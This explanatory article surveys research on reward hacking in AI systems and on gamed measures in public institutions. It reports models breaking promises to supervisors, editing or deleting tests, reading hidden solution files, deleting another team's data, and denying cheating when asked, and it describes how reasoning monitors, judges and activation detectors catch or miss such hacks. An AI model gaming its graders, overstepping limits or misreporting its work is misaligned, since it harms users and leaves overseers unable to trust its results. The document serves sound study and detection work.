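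The final design sets two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and that users prefer single ones. Another copy learns the reverse. A shorter account by the same researchers, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the result as:

grader gap = (rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them) − (rate of double quotes when users prefer them)

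If the first copy used double quotes 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero. (For the main comparison, the researchers used log-odds instead of percentages, because a rate that is already near 0% or 100% has little room to move.)

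They applied this to four checkpoints, or versions of a model saved at different stages of training, from one capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They tested three aspects of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU regulation. To do this, they trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint and ran them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

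On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever party the researchers set against the grader. Pairings that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints hadn't simply become more responsive to everybody's preferences. The gap clearly grew on short programming problems, but results were mixed on some longer tasks.

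The next experiment used honesty in place of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its task only with that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents taught | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task; leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
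| Grader rewards honesty; leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise close to 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so the documents in the top row didn't make an honest model dishonest. But in the row below, the same checkpoint almost stopped breaking its promise once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after reading either set of documents, perhaps because both sets drew attention to honesty. A second test, in which the model could succeed by falsifying regulatory reports, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one later.

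### How far the result reaches

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three sets of tasks, it found that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because that model still favoured users more than the original model did. Even so, the result makes a small gap in the grader's favour poor evidence about any single model.

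Better support comes from two models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. In one, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap on one style choice was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other, based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2. Redwood had independently formed the impression that the first model had become more strongly reward-seeking than the second.

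Every gap was measured in models that were given thousands of false documents, but the conclusion is about models that weren't. The inference holds only if the documents changed just the intended beliefs, and the researchers didn't broadly compare the treated and untreated models on unrelated tasks. If the documents about the grader were more convincing than the rest, they would inflate the gap at every checkpoint, but that wouldn't easily explain why the gap grew. I therefore trust the growth more than the size of any one gap.

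The growth also comes from a single training run without safety training, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's released o3 model, or any other public model, would behave this way. A gap of zero in a new model wouldn't prove much either, because the documents might not have changed its beliefs. In some more complex tasks, models often didn't recall the documents at all.

The experiment also doesn't show why a model follows the grader. The model might seek approval for its own sake, or because approval protects some other objective, for instance by making its developers less likely to modify it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives similar to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking itself.

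### If the outcomes are good, does the objective matter?

As long as the wire from the button to the lamp is intact, someone who only wants a well-lit room doesn't need to know whether the system seeks light or button presses. More generally, people who care only about outcomes don't need to know which of two objectives a system has if both would lead to the same behaviour in every situation it will ever meet.

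Knowing a system's objective helps to predict its behaviour in situations that nobody has tried. Hubinger and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that seeks to fill its vacuum cleaner with dust. It cleans the floor very well until it discovers that it can collect more by vacuuming the soil out of a potted plant. Anyone who knew the robot's objective could have predicted this, even though its record of clean floors gave no sign of it.

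Accurate outcome data can still mislead, as the late o3 checkpoint shows. The copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty broke its promise in 9% of cases, while the copy with the opposite belief did so in 87%. An inspector who tested only the first copy would have recorded its rate correctly, but that rate would have been a very poor predictor of the second copy's behaviour.

Højmark and colleagues argue that reward-seekers are most likely to go wrong where developers have the least data on outcomes, such as when no grader is present or the grader can't recognise bad work. A reward-seeker might also pass safety tests because it expects them to reward good behaviour, and training it on its failures might only teach it what graders look for. These arguments seem sensible to me, but the experiment didn't test them. It varied what the models believed a grader rewarded, but didn't measure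 what they did when they believed there was no grader.

An inferred objective only lets developers predict what a system will do, and the inference can be wrong. If they can easily test the system under the new conditions, and a failure there would do little damage, they will learn more by measuring the outcome than by working out what the system pursues.

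## How is reward hacking detected in AI systems?

To find out whether a system is exploiting its training score, developers can check it against a second score that is impractical to use all the time, put it in a test environment with planted traps, or examine its text and internal calculations. They need this other evidence because they would have trained on a trustworthy score if they had one that was practical to use. These methods mostly look for divergence between the score and the goal, or for particular exploits. The experiment with contrasting beliefs about the grader was designed to answer a separate question, whether a system seeks reward as such.

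### Comparing two scores during training

If a second score exists, developers can track both scores on the same outputs during training, as Gao and colleagues did with their gold model. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) did this with legal questions in *Better Call Reward*. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on a proxy that counted citations, legal terms and words, and ignored whether the answer was right. Their independent score gave 1 for a correct yes or no, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. During training, the proxy rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50%, no better than guessing, to 7.2%.

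One measure of the divergence is the rolling correlation between the proxy and the independent score, calculated over a moving window of recent answers. A value near 1 means the proxy favours correct answers, and a value near 0 means it does not indicate whether an answer is correct. The correlation ended at −0.02.

The other number is the regret gap:

regret gap = (rise in proxy) − α × (rise in independent score)

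Both rises are measured from the start of training, and α is how many points the proxy rose for each point the independent score rose during the first tenth of training. Suppose α is 2, the independent score has risen by 0.3 and the proxy has risen by 1.5. The gap is then 1.5 − (2 × 0.3) = 0.9, which is how much more the proxy has risen than the early ratio would predict. If the proxy always equalled three times the independent score, α would be 3 and the gap would stay at zero. In the legal experiment, the gap ended at about 1.1.

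The correlation stayed near zero during training, which suggests that this proxy never tracked correctness, rather than that optimisation made it worse. The regret gap assumes that the two scores moved together in the first tenth of training. But by step 45 of 476, accuracy on a smaller test set had already fallen from 50% to 33% while the proxy rose, so α came from a period when the scores were already diverging.

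The choice of independent score matters even more. Before training, the model got 50% of the questions right and 40% wrong, an average score of 0.10. Afterwards it got 7.2% right and about 3.7% wrong, an average of about 0.035. This is a small drop on a scale from −1 to 1, even though accuracy collapsed, because the model answered far fewer questions and so made fewer mistakes. Someone who prefers no answer to a wrong one might see little harm in the change, but anyone who needed an answer would find the model almost useless.

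The scores don't show the cause either. The model had to put its answer at the end, and could write at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words). Its average output grew from 136 tokens to about 250, so it may have learned to avoid committing to an answer, or it may have reached the limit before giving one. Sahoo and Shenk say that testing the trained model with a higher limit would show which explanation is right.

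Another diagnostic needed no correct answers. It rated how lawyerly an output looked, using the same three features as the proxy. After training, almost every output scored near the maximum, so the diagnostic could no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. A check on the form of the citations also failed. All 12 case names that the software extracted from one set of the trained model's answers looked plausible, including "Boxx v. Long", which appeared five times. Only a search of a case database could show which cases exist.

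A second score can expose reward hacking even when performance on the goal doesn't fall. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems that review contracts for violations. One language model reviews the contracts, another judges its explanations, and an optimiser keeps rewriting the reviewer's instructions to raise the score. In one case, the optimiser added an instruction to begin every explanation with a standard preamble full of terms the judge rewarded. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the reviewer's precision at finding defects did not change.

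Wahi could check the findings without relying on the judge because human reviewers had already decided whether each clause was a violation. New contracts graded by the same judge would probably have shown the same false improvement, because the preamble would have worked on them too. The percentages are rough. Both could come from the same set only if it had at least 65 cases, and most of Wahi's test sets had fewer than 20, so the two rates probably cover different sets of explanations. In a related paper, Wahi uses a falling independent score as the working sign of overoptimisation, but accepts that it misses cases like the preamble, where quality stays the same.

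The comparison also fails when both scores contain the same mistake. In another of Wahi's cases, a software bug recorded some violations as acceptable. The reviewer correctly flagged a contract that lacked required tax clauses, but this was scored as an error because the label was wrong, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the instructions. Anyone who checked the result against the same labels would have concluded that the system had improved.

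### Planting shortcuts and counting who takes them

Investigators who build their own test know where the shortcuts are. One simple trap is a test case that no system can pass honestly. Wahi's team accidentally wrote one that required the reviewer to flag a full stop as a fatal violation. Some runs passed all 47 cases, including this one, because the agents had found saved answers in their workspace and copied them. In a clean workspace, the same system passed 68.1% of the cases. An impossible test case can reveal that answers have leaked even if nobody knows how, but it doesn't detect tricks that work without the answers, such as the preamble.

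*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI agents three data-analysis tasks containing shortcuts that the agents were free to ignore. Each agent wrote a program to make predictions and could check its score on a visible test as often as it liked. A hidden test without the shortcuts showed whether the improvement was real.

| Task | Shortcut on the visible test | Runs judged to be hacking |
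|---|---|---|
| Predict a number for each row, where several rows share a source, such as one user | Average the known results for the same source, which the hidden test doesn't include | 82.5% |
| Predict a number when the training data contain near-copies of each test row | Copy the result from a near-copy | 72.5% |
| Predict coin flips from random numbers | Keep trying until a program happens to match the visible answers | 16.3% |

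Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, read the record of each run and judged whether its final program was a hack. They classified 57.1% of runs as hacking. They agreed on 93.6% of the 1,258 runs, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.87. On the coin flips, kappa was 0.52 because the judges differed on how much luck in a score to allow. A third model, which hadn't taken part as an agent, classified 59.5% of all runs as hacking.

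Agreement between judges doesn't mean they are right. People labelled 31 runs, deliberately favouring difficult cases, such as those where the judges had disagreed. Each judge matched the human label in 19 of the 25 cases where everyone gave a clear answer. Accuracy across all runs is probably higher, since the sample was harder than average. The hacking runs also did much worse on the hidden test than on the visible one, but the judges had seen both scores, so this isn't an independent check.

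A larger problem is deciding what counts as a hack. Using the results of a user's earlier rows is ordinary statistics if the program will go on to serve the same users, and a standard method that predicts from the most similar rows will exploit near-copies even if nobody intends it. The judges were told to count such programs as hacks if they failed on the hidden test. But in half the runs, the agents' instructions explicitly ruled out gains from overlap and duplication, and the hacking rate was still 54.0%, against 60.2% in the other half. So some of the overall 57.1% may be ordinary modelling, but misunderstanding can't easily explain most of it. In 59% of the 681 runs that both judges called hacks, the agent's own writing identified the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid.

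The final program was often not enough to identify a hack. In 272 of those 681 runs (40%), neither judge found the exploit directly visible in the submitted code. Identifying any of the 41 agreed hacks on the coin-flip task required the record of the work. An agent that tries hundreds of programs and submits the luckiest one may hand in normal code, so that the hack is visible only in the failed attempts.

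*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) detects reward hacking without a judge. Its test, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, gives a model text-based games such as Wordle and Battleship, and a small file system. In some games, a hidden file contains the solution or the game's code contains an exploitable bug. In two-player games, the model can find a file with its opponent's instructions, or one that lets it insert text into what the opponent reads. Software records a hack whenever the model opens the solution file, exploits the bug or takes another forbidden action.

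Roth and colleagues tested 12 models on 21 games, with three games in a row in each run. The models hacked in 17.2% of runs on average, from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The rate also varied by type of hack, at 34.8% for bugs, 17.5% for reading the opponent's instructions, 12.7% for solution files and 3.8% for tampering with what the opponent read.

A fixed rule gives the same verdict every time, but it can still be wrong about what happened. A model might open a file out of curiosity, and the instructions for Wordle didn't forbid it. Bugs are easier still to trigger by accident. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players may never put a larger disk on a smaller one, the faulty code accepts exactly that mistake. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma 4 31B used bugs in 40% and 36% of runs but never committed any of the other hacks, which is what one would expect from models that break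 rules by mistake. (A model that was willing to exploit bugs but not to snoop would look the same.)

Repetition is better evidence of a deliberate hack than a single instance. When Roth and colleagues let three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, a model that had opened the solution file once almost always did so again. Models also hacked more when the games were harder, so a hacking rate measured on easy tasks may underestimate the rate on hard ones. Software that checks only for planted hacks will miss any that the designers didn't think of.

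Four models took both tests, and their results hardly resemble each other:

| Model | BaitBench | Hack-Verifiable TextArena |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.3% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 20.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.3% | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% | 19.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 hacked more than three times as often as Kimi K2.5 on one test and half as often on the other. Part of the reason is that Kimi often didn't do the work. It recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 BaitBench runs, and its hacking rate in the other 79 was 46.8%. A system can get a low hacking rate by not doing the work, so the rate is more informative alongside a measure of how much honest work the system did.

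### Rates for current models

The newest figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. An agent cheats, by the tracker's definition, if it interferes with the scoring, meets a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or oversteps a limit it should respect, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

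| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

(The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).)

This definition is broader than reward hacking. The agent that deleted the file harmed another team, but it may not have exploited any flaw in a score. Small differences between the best models also mean little, because 25 scenarios with five repeats make only 125 runs, so a rate of 0.8% would be a single case. The difference between 4% and 50% is far too large to be luck. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

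A low rate of detected reward hacking can mean that the audit missed cases. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks. When the instructions didn't mention cheating, 37.1% of successful attempts involved it, for example by finding published solutions on the web or reading the answer from the test's own files. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had reported cheating in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful attempts. The rates aren't fully comparable, since the 0.3% includes failed attempts and the audits may have covered different models, but such different results make it hard to trust any single audit. Stern warnings reduced cheating and shifted it from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure, so an auditor who checked only for web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

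Asking models whether they cheated is unreliable. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and most did not admit it when asked, according to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026).

### Looking for signs of cheating without a true score

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often have a second model read it for signs of cheating. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that this visible reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence.

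Where an optimiser rewrites a system's instructions, as in Wahi's case, investigators can read those instructions instead of the model's reasoning. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) rewarded a model for bad behaviour, such as agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI. In some runs an optimiser rewrote the instructions, and in others reinforcement learning changed the model itself. Among systems that hacked often, the rewritten instructions described the hack more consistently than the trained models' reasoning did. The language models that judged this agreed with human labels 88% of the time, compared with 93% agreement between two people.

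The setup of the comparison somewhat favours the instructions, because Biddulph and Carroll chose hacks that a model can carry out without written reasoning and, in most runs, asked the optimiser to look for hacks. Instructions that produced only occasional hacking were also much less explicit.

Another approach is to test how much of its reasoning a model needs to earn the reward. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, start from the idea that cheating is usually easier than solving the problem. They cut the model's reasoning off at several points, make it answer immediately, and record how often the answer earns the reward. Their score, TRACE, is the average over all the cut-offs.

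Suppose Wang and colleagues cut a model's reasoning at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. An honest model might earn the reward 10%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 90% of the time, for a score of 0.34. A model that copied the answer from a hint might earn it 90% of the time at every point, for a score of 0.90, however convincing its reasoning looks. An investigator can't know in advance what score an honest model would get, so they use the model's average score before training as the threshold and treat anything higher as a hack.

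They tested this on small models that they had trained to exploit planted loopholes. In one set of maths problems, the correct answer appeared in the question disguised as an ID number. In another, the grader accepted any negative number. Some models learned to reason normally and then put a minus sign before the result, which someone reading the reasoning could easily miss. When forced to answer early, these models gave negative numbers from the start.

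The usual measure of such detectors is F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hacks caught, and equals 1 only if both are perfect. In a test with the disguised answers, TRACE scored close to 1, while a much larger model that read the reasoning scored about 0.7. On programming problems with the solution in the prompt, TRACE scored only 0.6, but the model that read the reasoning scored below 0.1.

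To find out which responses were hacks, Wang and colleagues replaced the correct hint with a wrong one and checked which answers then failed. For the faulty grader, they marked the answers again with the fault removed. Both checks require an investigator who already knows the loophole, but TRACE scores can also help to find an unknown one. When Wang and colleagues sorted responses into two groups by score and had a language model compare the groups, the model identified the ID numbers as the source of the answers.

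TRACE can give a false alarm when a model that isn't cheating keeps writing long after it has found the answer, or when the question is easy enough to answer without reasoning. It can miss hacks if the model was already cheating before training, because that raises the detection threshold. It also relies on cheating taking little effort. A model that has to decode a hint in several steps may not have the answer until late in its reasoning, but it usually has to write those steps down, and another model that read the reasoning did catch such hints.

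Other detectors use the model's internals. A gradient shows how training would change a model's internal numbers to make a given response more likely. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) calculate a gradient for each response and compress it into a short list of numbers. Software then sorts the lists into two groups, and an inspector (a language model in the experiments) reads the 16 most typical responses from each to decide which group contains the cheating responses.

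On programming problems, this method reached an F1 of about 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for TRACE and 0.1 for a model reading the reasoning. It did equally well on logic questions from a law school admission test. But the software always divides responses into two groups, even if none are hacks, so the inspector has to notice when the division is meaningless. The method also got worse once more than 90% of responses were hacks, because the software tends to form groups of similar size.

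The evidence that the method works is stronger for programming than for logic. For mathematics and programming, the researchers again swapped the hints to identify the hacks. For the logic questions, they had GPT-5 read the reasoning and label a correct answer as a hack if the reasoning didn't support it. The logic result therefore shows that gradients can predict GPT-5's labels, and both GPT-5 and the gradient method would count a hack with convincing reasoning as honest.

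Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it writes each token, to detect reward hacking in *HACKTRACE*. They collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems. The instructions encouraged cheating, for instance by making a passing test the only goal. They then trained simple classifiers to recognise the activations that went with shortcuts such as deleting a test or writing the expected outputs directly into the program.

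Jiang and colleagues trained the classifiers to recognise attempts at cheating, whether or not they worked. An agent that deletes one failing test but still fails another has tried to cheat, yet a detector trained only on successful exploits would learn to treat the attempt as honest. An early version of the labels missed thousands of failed attempts, mostly because it left out many runs that had failed the visible tests.

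The best version of the detector combined activations with simple features of the finished code. Given one cheating and one honest attempt at the same problem, it scored the cheating attempt higher 99.7% of the time. Many of its alarms could still be false, because the model rarely cheated without encouragement, taking shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts. In 10,000 attempts with 90 cheats, a detector that catches 95% of cheats and wrongly flags 2% of honest attempts would raise about 86 correct alarms and 198 false ones, so fewer than a third of its alarms would be correct.

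The labels came from GPT-5.4, which read the finished files and the test results. A second model's labels matched an earlier version of these in 95.9% of cases, and a partly automated human audit of 305 attempts matched the final version in 97.0%. But many of the cheats were easy to find, because where agents could edit the tests, 98.2% of cheats involved changing them, which comparing the test files before and after would also reveal. Since every label depends on evidence in the finished work, the result doesn't show whether activations would reveal cheating by agents like those in the coin-flip task, whose submitted code looks normal.

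## Which changes to measures and incentives have worked in public institutions?

An authority that finds its measure has failed can add other measures, reward something different, make the figures harder to fake, or stop publishing them. Governments have tried all four, though seldom as deliberate experiments. In several cases a neighbouring region or country made no change, so researchers can compare the two.

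### Many indicators instead of one

In May 2025 the UN Secretary-General appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP to recommend indicators to use alongside GDP. A year later, the group's *Counting What Counts* (2026) proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators in four components.

| Component | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths in conflict; greenhouse gas emissions |
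| Current well-being | 14 | Household disposable income; healthy life expectancy; loneliness |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Wealth share of the richest 1%; women's hourly pay relative to men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Stock of buildings and machines; share of people who think most others can be trusted |

The reasoning resembles that of the multitask model. If everyone watches only GDP, a government gains little by looking after what GDP leaves out. With the dashboard, a country whose cities raised their output by burning more coal would at least look worse on the indicator for fine particles in city air. The experts also limited the list to outcomes, leaving out means such as research capacity, to keep the dashboard easy to interpret. This should also make gaming harder, because a minister can raise school spending much faster than children's reading scores.

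Some of the indicators still look easy to game, such as the share of rural people who live within two kilometres of an all-season road. A government that wanted only to raise this share would build short, cheap roads past as many villages as possible, whether or not the roads led to a market or a hospital.

A bigger difficulty, which the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP accepts, is that when one of the 31 indicators improves and another gets worse, nobody can tell from the dashboard whether the country is better off overall. A government can also publicise only the indicators that improved. Even if its policies had no effect, and each indicator had an even chance of improving in a given year, independently of the others, it could report at least ten improvements in more than 98% of years.

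Combining the measures into a single index requires someone to choose the weights, and that choice can determine whether the index rises or falls. If incomes rise by 4% and a measure of health falls by 3%, an index with equal weights rises by 0.5%, while one that gives health 60% of the weight falls by 0.2%. The experts discussed two possible headline numbers. One would adjust average household income for inequality. The other would also reduce the result wherever health, the environment or another aspect of life fell short of a benchmark. Its weights would come from people's preferences, which researchers have estimated for life expectancy but not for some of the other aspects. The group couldn't agree on either number. A single index would also share one of GDP's problems, since officials under pressure to raise it would focus on whichever components would raise it most easily.

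Governments disagree about this too. In talks led by Spain and Malaysia, some participants want no headline number, some want a few, and others want a single index, according to the United Nations (2026). In September 2026, member states received a paper that drew on more than 160 submissions. The talks resumed in November and are meant to produce a General Assembly resolution.

Nobody can yet test whether this dashboard changes what governments do. The experts admit that earlier schemes had little political influence. GDP comes out every quarter, but figures for several of the indicators arrive two to four years late, so voters would often judge ministers on their predecessors' record. The group wants governments to build the indicators into their budgets, as New Zealand, Ireland and Italy have done with similar measures. That would give the indicators more influence, but it would also give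 officials more reason to game them. The September paper raises the possibility of using such measures to help allocate development finance. Poor countries would then have a reason to look worse off than they are, much as the income limit for World Bank aid seems to have kept some autocracies from exaggerating their growth.

### Adding pollution to officials' reviews

China's central government added new measures to the reviews that decide officials' careers, alongside the existing growth targets. In late 2005 it made cutting sulphur dioxide, a pollutant that comes largely from burning coal, the main criterion for assessing city mayors and party secretaries. Chen, Li and Lu (2018), in *Career concerns and multitasking local bureaucrats*, found that both emissions and GDP growth fell significantly as a result. Officials in cities with stricter goals were willing to give up growth to meet them.

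Provincial governors got water-quality targets at about the same time. The first targets covered 25 monitoring points on rivers in the Huai basin from 2005, and the government added 47 river points elsewhere from 2008. *Environmental Protection for Bureaucratic Promotion* (Lin, Sun and Zhao, 2018) compared changes at these points with changes at about 420 others that didn't count towards anyone's review. The targets reduced chemical oxygen demand, a standard measure of organic pollution, by about 7.5%, and ammonia by about 6.5%.

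Career incentives seem to explain the improvement. Governors can't normally be promoted if they will be 65 or older when their term ends. Chemical oxygen demand at the assessed points fell by about 9% where the governor was young enough to be promoted and rose by about 5% where the governor was too old.

Lin and colleagues also argue that officials cleaned up only what the reviews counted, because dissolved oxygen, which fish need and which the reviews didn't yet include, did not improve. The estimate for dissolved oxygen is too imprecise to be strong evidence for this. The data are compatible with an improvement of up to 11%, which would be larger than the fall in either pollutant that the reviews counted.

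There is better evidence that officials concentrated their efforts where and when water quality was measured. Local agencies ran most of the stations and sampled the water by hand once a month. In some reported cases, a reservoir upstream released water just before sampling day to dilute the pollution. China also had a smaller network of automatic stations that took readings six times a day and published them immediately. Overall, the automatic stations showed at least as much improvement as the manual ones, so most of the clean-up was probably real. But the automatic readings improved less the further a station was from an assessed point, up to 50 kilometres away, while the manual readings improved by about the same amount at every distance in that range. Manual stations on provincial borders, where the targets tended to be toughest, also reported extra improvement that the automatic stations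 didn't clearly confirm.

Lin and colleagues suggest that officials concentrated their real efforts near the assessed points and that some diluted the water before manual sampling. There were so few automatic stations that chance could explain part of the difference, but the pattern fits the earlier finding that factories just upstream of a monitoring station cleaned up far more than those just downstream.

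Deaths from digestive cancers, which researchers have linked to dirty water, fell by about 7% near the assessed points, or 0.4 deaths a year for every 10,000 people. Local officials were not judged on cancer deaths, so they had no reason to falsify these figures. Deaths from other causes did not change significantly. The main reason for doubt is that cancers usually take many years to develop, and the data end only seven years after the first targets and four years after the second.

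The clean-up was expensive. GDP growth in the affected counties fell by about one percentage point, from an average of around 15%. Lin and colleagues put the cost at roughly 11 million yuan for each life saved, while other research usually values a life at less than 1 million. Their figure is a rough estimate from a preliminary draft, and the only benefit of cleaner water it includes is fewer deaths from digestive cancer. Some of the lost output may have been worth little, if officials had promoted it only to meet their growth targets. Even so, the clean-up probably cost more than it needed to, because local governments often shut small factories at the last minute instead of planning ahead.

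Adding a criterion can change what officials do, and it can help people the old criteria left out. But officials then pursue the new measure the same way they pursued the old one, so it matters a great deal where the monitors are and who reads them.

### Taking the readings out of officials' hands

China automated its air pollution monitoring. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) examined how reported levels of PM₁₀, airborne particles up to ten micrometres across, changed on the day each station switched over. Reported levels jumped by 35% and stayed at the higher level. Installing a new instrument doesn't change the air, so the jump suggests that the old readings were too low.

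The study covered 654 stations in 123 cities. According to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), the estimated change was positive in more than 70% of the cities, so a few dishonest cities can't account for the average. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the results and found that they held under different adjustments for weather. They also looked for a jump in satellite measurements of haze and found none in the full sample, so the readings had changed without a change in the air.

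The 35% includes any honest errors from old equipment or methods that read too low, as well as deliberate under-reporting. In an earlier version of the paper, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) reported that the gap was larger in poorer cities and in cities where the air really was dirtier. The larger gap in dirtier cities suggests deliberate under-reporting, because officials there had more to hide, but poorer cities may also have had the worst instruments.

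Either way, residents had been misled. After the switch, online searches for face masks roughly tripled and searches for air filters rose by 28%. Such searches predict purchases well, so people had presumably been buying too little protection because they thought the air was cleaner than it was.

Automation made the readings more reliable but didn't in itself make the air cleaner. A monitor records only the air around it, so an official could still improve the reading by moving traffic to another street. Lin and colleagues summarise research showing that better checking reduces pollution in some cases but not others. In a randomised trial in India, pollution fell after researchers gave environmental auditors a reason to report truthfully. In China, firms paid a charge on the emissions they reported. Government inspections helped to verify those reports but didn't reduce the emissions.

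### What happened when Wales stopped ranking schools

If pressure on a measure does more harm than good, removing the pressure should help. Until 2001, the authorities in England and Wales published every secondary school's exam results, which newspapers turned into league tables. That July, the Welsh government, which had recently taken charge of its own education policy, announced that it would stop publishing the results. Pupils in both countries continued to take the same kind of exams, GCSEs, at 16.

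*A natural experiment in school accountability* (Burgess, Wilson and Worth, 2010) compared Welsh schools with similar English ones before and after the change. It estimated that the average Welsh pupil's total was 1.92 grades lower than it would have been without the change, or about one grade lower in each of two subjects. The share of pupils with at least five passes at grade C or above, which newspapers used for their rankings, was 3.4 percentage points lower. These effects are large, about the size of the gain from cutting class sizes by 30%, on optimistic estimates.

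Gaming the rankings, for example by giving extra help only to pupils on the border between a D and a C, can't explain most of English schools' lead. That kind of gaming would have raised the share of pupils with five good passes much more than the total of all grades, which the newspapers didn't rank. But relative to the usual differences between schools, the lead was almost the same on both measures.

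Both measures come from the same exams, so a school that spent its lessons drilling pupils in exam technique would have raised both. To rule out such drilling, researchers would need a separate test with no consequences for schools, like the federal one that cast doubt on the gains in Texas. Opponents of league tables also hope that teachers will give more time to things that exams don't cover, which the study didn't measure.

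Vocational qualifications also complicate the comparison, because they counted towards both measures. England introduced new ones in 2005 and Wales in 2007. The gap in total grades peaked at 3.88 in 2006 and narrowed to 2.03 in 2008. Burgess and colleagues think the qualifications had only a small effect. In England in 2006, such qualifications supplied less than 10% of the total even among the weakest tenth of pupils.

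The damage was greatest in schools with the poorest pupils, and the top quarter of schools in the old tables showed no effect. One likely reason is that publicity puts the most pressure on schools with bad results. Schools could still publish their own figures, and 12 of the 17 in Cardiff did. The five that didn't had significantly worse results than the local average.

Wales reversed the policy in 2011. The University of Bristol's *Raising school attainment and informing parent choice* partly credits the research and its press coverage for the reversal.

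### A target that shortened real waits

Pressure also helped in English hospitals. In 2000, patients could wait up to 18 months for planned treatment. The government lowered this limit to 12 months in 2003, 6 months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008, according to OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want*. Hospitals received public ratings, and managers of those that did badly faced strong sanctions, a policy critics called "targets and terror".

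Scotland had the same kind of health service but didn't adopt this regime. *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared the shares of people on the two countries' waiting lists who had waited more than 6, 9 and 12 months. Long waits became less common in England relative to Scotland. Published and unpublished figures both showed this improvement, though they differed on its size, so it wasn't just a product of the figures the government chose to publish.

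A limit on waiting can still distort care. Suppose a surgeon has one free slot and two patients, one with a painful knee who has waited five months and three weeks, and one with a more serious condition who has waited a month. If the limit is six months, the hospital must give the slot to the knee patient to meet its target. Researchers looked for such damage in England and found no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely monitored care or that patients left hospital in worse health, though they could only check the aspects of care for which they had data.

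The hospital waiting target may have done better than China's growth targets because it was closer to what people wanted. A city can raise its GDP by building a road that nobody needs, but patients benefit directly from a shorter wait, and the most obvious way for a hospital to shorten its waiting list is to treat the people on it.

### Designing a measure that people will try to game

Strathern's maxim, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, implies that the last two cases should both have failed. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) gives more practical advice on choosing measures that remain useful under some pressure. It advises designers to agree on the goal first, since no measure can track a goal they don't agree on, and then to work out what causes what. A teacher who skips the second step might notice that pupils who ask questions learn more, and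 start giving marks for questions. Pupils would then ask more of them, including pointless ones.

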